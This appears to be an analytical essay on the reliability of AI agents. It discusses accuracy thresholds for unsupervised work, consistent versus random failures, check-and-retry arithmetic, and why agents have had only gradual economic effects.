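Rabanser and colleagues estimate that agents working alone in high-stakes settings need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before unpredictable failures stop mattering. The table shows what different accuracy levels mean for a task that an agent repeats 100 times. An agent like B from the first section fails at random, while one like A fails the same tasks every time.

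| Success in one run | Average failures in 100 runs | All 100 succeed, agent like B | All 100 succeed, agent like A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% | 90% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% | 99.9% |
| 99.999% | 0.001 | 99.9% | 99.999% |

With an agent like A, the only uncertainty is whether it can do the chosen task, which a short trial would show. With an agent like B, a successful trial is weak evidence about the next 100 runs. The difference between the two agents becomes small only when B's failure rate per run is far below one divided by the number of runs. Over 10,000 runs, an agent like B with 99.999% accuracy still has only a 90% chance of making no errors.

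The group doesn't derive its range from the cost of failures, but a simple rule can. If a person can check a result for a cost k and would catch any failure, and an unnoticed failure costs L, leaving the agent unchecked is cheaper when:

failure rate < k / L

If checking an agent's work costs $2, an agent that fails 10% of the time can work unchecked as long as a failure costs less than $20. If a failure costs $2,000, the agent needs 99.9% accuracy, and if it costs $200,000, it needs 99.999%. The group's range therefore suits work where a failure costs 1,000 to 100,000 times as much as a check, and much office work is less demanding.

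Rabanser and colleagues describe an Air Canada case that shows how costs arise when nobody checks an AI's answers. The airline's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. He bought a full-price flight to a funeral, but the airline refused him a refund because its policy did not allow one. A tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay damages, rejecting its argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity.

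By contrast, programmers widely use coding assistants that make mistakes, because they can review the code before using it. Princeton's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) asks NIST, the US standards agency, to have evaluators state which kind of use a result supports. It argues that 90% accuracy may be enough for an agent that assists a person but not for one that acts alone.

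The two kinds of use can be hard to tell apart. Karpathy points out that driverless cars have remote operators, so companies have partly moved the human out of passengers' sight. People don't meet the 99.9% standard on every task either, since human respondents scored 92% on GAIA. Organisations manage human error with second checks and procedures for difficult cases, and they can do the same for agents.

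The group also suggests that companies set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent goes into production. A minimum for outcome consistency alone would be a mistake, because an agent that fails every time would pass it. A minimum for all-run success would rule out such an agent.

### Checking and retrying

A company can also make an agent more dependable by checking its results and rerunning the tasks that failed. The next table assumes that the agent is 90% accurate and fails at random, and that the checks never reject a correct result.

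| Arrangement | Correct results | All 100 correct |
|---|---|---|
| One run, no check | 90% | 0.003% |
| Majority vote of five runs | 99.1% | 42% |
| Perfect check, one retry | 99% | 37% |
| Perfect check, up to two retries | 99.9% | 90% |
| Check that misses a tenth of failures, retries until a result passes | 98.9% | 33% |

Each retry cuts the failure rate tenfold if the check is perfect. With the imperfect check, 1% of attempts are wrong but still pass, and more retries can't remove those errors, so the quality of the check matters more than the number of attempts.

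Voting and retrying don't help an agent that always fails the same tasks, because it fails them again on every attempt. The chance that all 100 runs succeed stays at 90%. A good check is still useful, because the company can give the tasks it flags to a person. Retrying is also not enough when a failed attempt does harm, for example by sending a payment or deleting a file.

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) gives some evidence of how often repeating a task would fail to reveal an error. It reports that models which took similar steps in every run were generally more likely to be right. On hard questions, however, where the average success rate was below 40%, a grader marked the answers wrong in 52 of 61 such cases. About 30% of those 52 were correct answers in different words, which leaves roughly 36 real errors. Many errors are unsurprising on questions this hard, but an operator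 who trusted repetition would have missed most of them.

Having several different models vote on an answer may not solve the problem. Rabanser and colleagues note that the classical argument for voting assumes the voters' errors are independent, whereas language models often share training data and fail in similar ways.

For a task that repeats exactly, one fixed plan may work better than 100 separate attempts. The group speculates about agents that explore different strategies during development but follow a single plan after deployment. A person could then test that plan thoroughly once, which would make an agent like B more like A.

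Errors also accumulate when several tools work in sequence. Kahn describes an analysis of three medical AI tools with accuracies of 90%, 85% and 97%, which together score 74%. That figure is the product of the three accuracies, so it holds only if the errors are independent and any one of them spoils the result. In practice, a small mistake in a doctor's notes may not change the diagnosis. Kahn's warning that one in four patients might be misdiagnosed is therefore closer to a worst case than a prediction.

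### Why agents have changed work slowly

Rabanser and colleagues hope their findings help explain why agents have had only gradual economic effects while their benchmark scores rose sharply. They present this as one cause among several. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, lists reliability as one of six barriers to artificial general intelligence. The group also points to human, social and organisational obstacles, which would remain even if agents worked perfectly.

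Evidence from companies is consistent with this explanation, but also with others. According to VentureBeat's summary of Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, 88% of enterprises have adopted AI, while agents still fail about one in three attempts on structured benchmarks. The adoption figure covers AI in general, so it doesn't show how many companies let agents work unattended or how much of their work they let agents do that way.

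The one-in-three failure rate also measures accuracy. The article calls it a gap between capability and reliability, but an agent that fails a third of its tasks would be hard to leave unsupervised even if it failed the same third every time. Low accuracy alone could therefore explain much of the caution. The AI Index adds that high benchmark scores do not always carry over to real work, and that models may have seen the test questions in training.

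User surveys have the same limitation. Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI. But that category included false statements, inaccuracies and the effort of checking answers, so it mostly reflects how often AI is wrong rather than whether its mistakes vary between runs.

Cost may also limit deployment. Karpathy had what he calls a perfect drive in a Waymo self-driving car around 2014, but in 2025 he told Patel that deployments were still small, mainly because they were not economical.

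If reliability is the main obstacle, companies should adopt agents fastest where failures do little harm or are easy to detect. Coding fits that prediction, but agents are also unusually accurate at coding, and their users there have the skills to set them up. A better test would compare tasks on which agents are equally accurate but differ in how hard mistakes are to find and fix.

The slow trend in the overall reliability score only weakly supports the economic argument. Companies respond to how dependable an agent is now, not to how fast reliability has improved relative to accuracy. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5's accuracy is almost four times Claude 3 Haiku's. An airline deciding whether to automate its customer service would care more about that increase than about the much smaller rise in outcome consistency.

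### Whether general progress will close the gap

Rabanser and colleagues say they could also be wrong because users may tolerate an agent that is right 99% of the time, even if its errors are completely unpredictable. They reply that 99% is not enough for unsupervised high-stakes work, and they don't think agents based on language models are on track for the accuracy such work requires, though they add that "time will tell".

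Whether the objection holds depends on the work. At 99% accuracy, an agent like B has a 37% chance of completing 100 repetitions without a failure, compared with 99% for one like A, so the pattern of failures still matters a great deal. But the objection holds when a failure costs only ten times as much as a check, because even 90% accuracy is then enough.

The claim that agents are not on track is harder to assess, because the group gives no calculation for it. In Princeton's scores, the average failure rate fell from 44% to 18% on τ-bench and from 62% to 27% on GAIA between the earlier agents and the 2026 models. The average release dates of the two sets are 14 months apart. If that pace continued, the failure rate would fall tenfold about every three years. Average accuracy would reach 99.9% in seven or eight years and 99.999% in 13 or 14.

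This projection is crude. The earlier group contains more small models, which makes progress look faster than it is, while growing investment could speed up future progress. The projection also describes agents without outside checks. A company that can check results well could reach 99.9% much sooner by retrying failed tasks, if the failures are mostly random.

A slower reliability trend would not show whether scaling alone can make AI reliable, because reliability that improves slowly with scale could still keep improving. According to Princeton's tracker, scaling alone will not solve the problem, and developers need targeted changes to training and design. In the paper, Rabanser and colleagues say more cautiously that their results suggest scaling is insufficient, but they leave the question open until someone runs studies that control for model size, training data and scaffold.

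Studies that compare models more directly suggest that general progress improves reliability somewhat. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested six sizes of the Qwen 3 model, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, with and without step-by-step reasoning. Larger models were more accurate and changed their answers less when researchers rephrased a question. Reasoning improved both results, but the models still changed many answers. This measure is closer to Princeton's prompt robustness than to its outcome consistency. The Princeton study also found that robustness generally improves with size, so the two studies don't conflict.

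In *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, the agents that diagnose software failures also became much more consistent with a stronger model. More reasoning effort changed their accuracy by a few points at most while taking up to seven times as long. Averaged over three models, simple scaffolds, which leave the investigation to the model, named the right cause first in 65% to 77% of cases. Hand-crafted agents, whose developers had prescribed some of the steps, did so in 16% to 53%. Fixed procedures can make an agent more predictable, but here they led agents to overlook decisive evidence. The result does not rule out improving reliability through better training.

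Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration and safety improved noticeably while consistency and discrimination did not. They think this suggests that companies deliberately trained for the first two, but acknowledge that they can't confirm it because the companies keep their training methods secret. The tracker omits this caveat and calls the improvement "evidence that intentional optimization works".

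Both improvements could also be by-products of higher accuracy, as the τ-bench confidence ratings suggest for calibration. Safety overlaps with accuracy because an agent that charges or refunds the wrong amount will usually also fail the task. A developer could distinguish between these explanations by training two copies of a model, giving only one extra training on confidence and rule-following, and comparing their reliability at equal accuracy.
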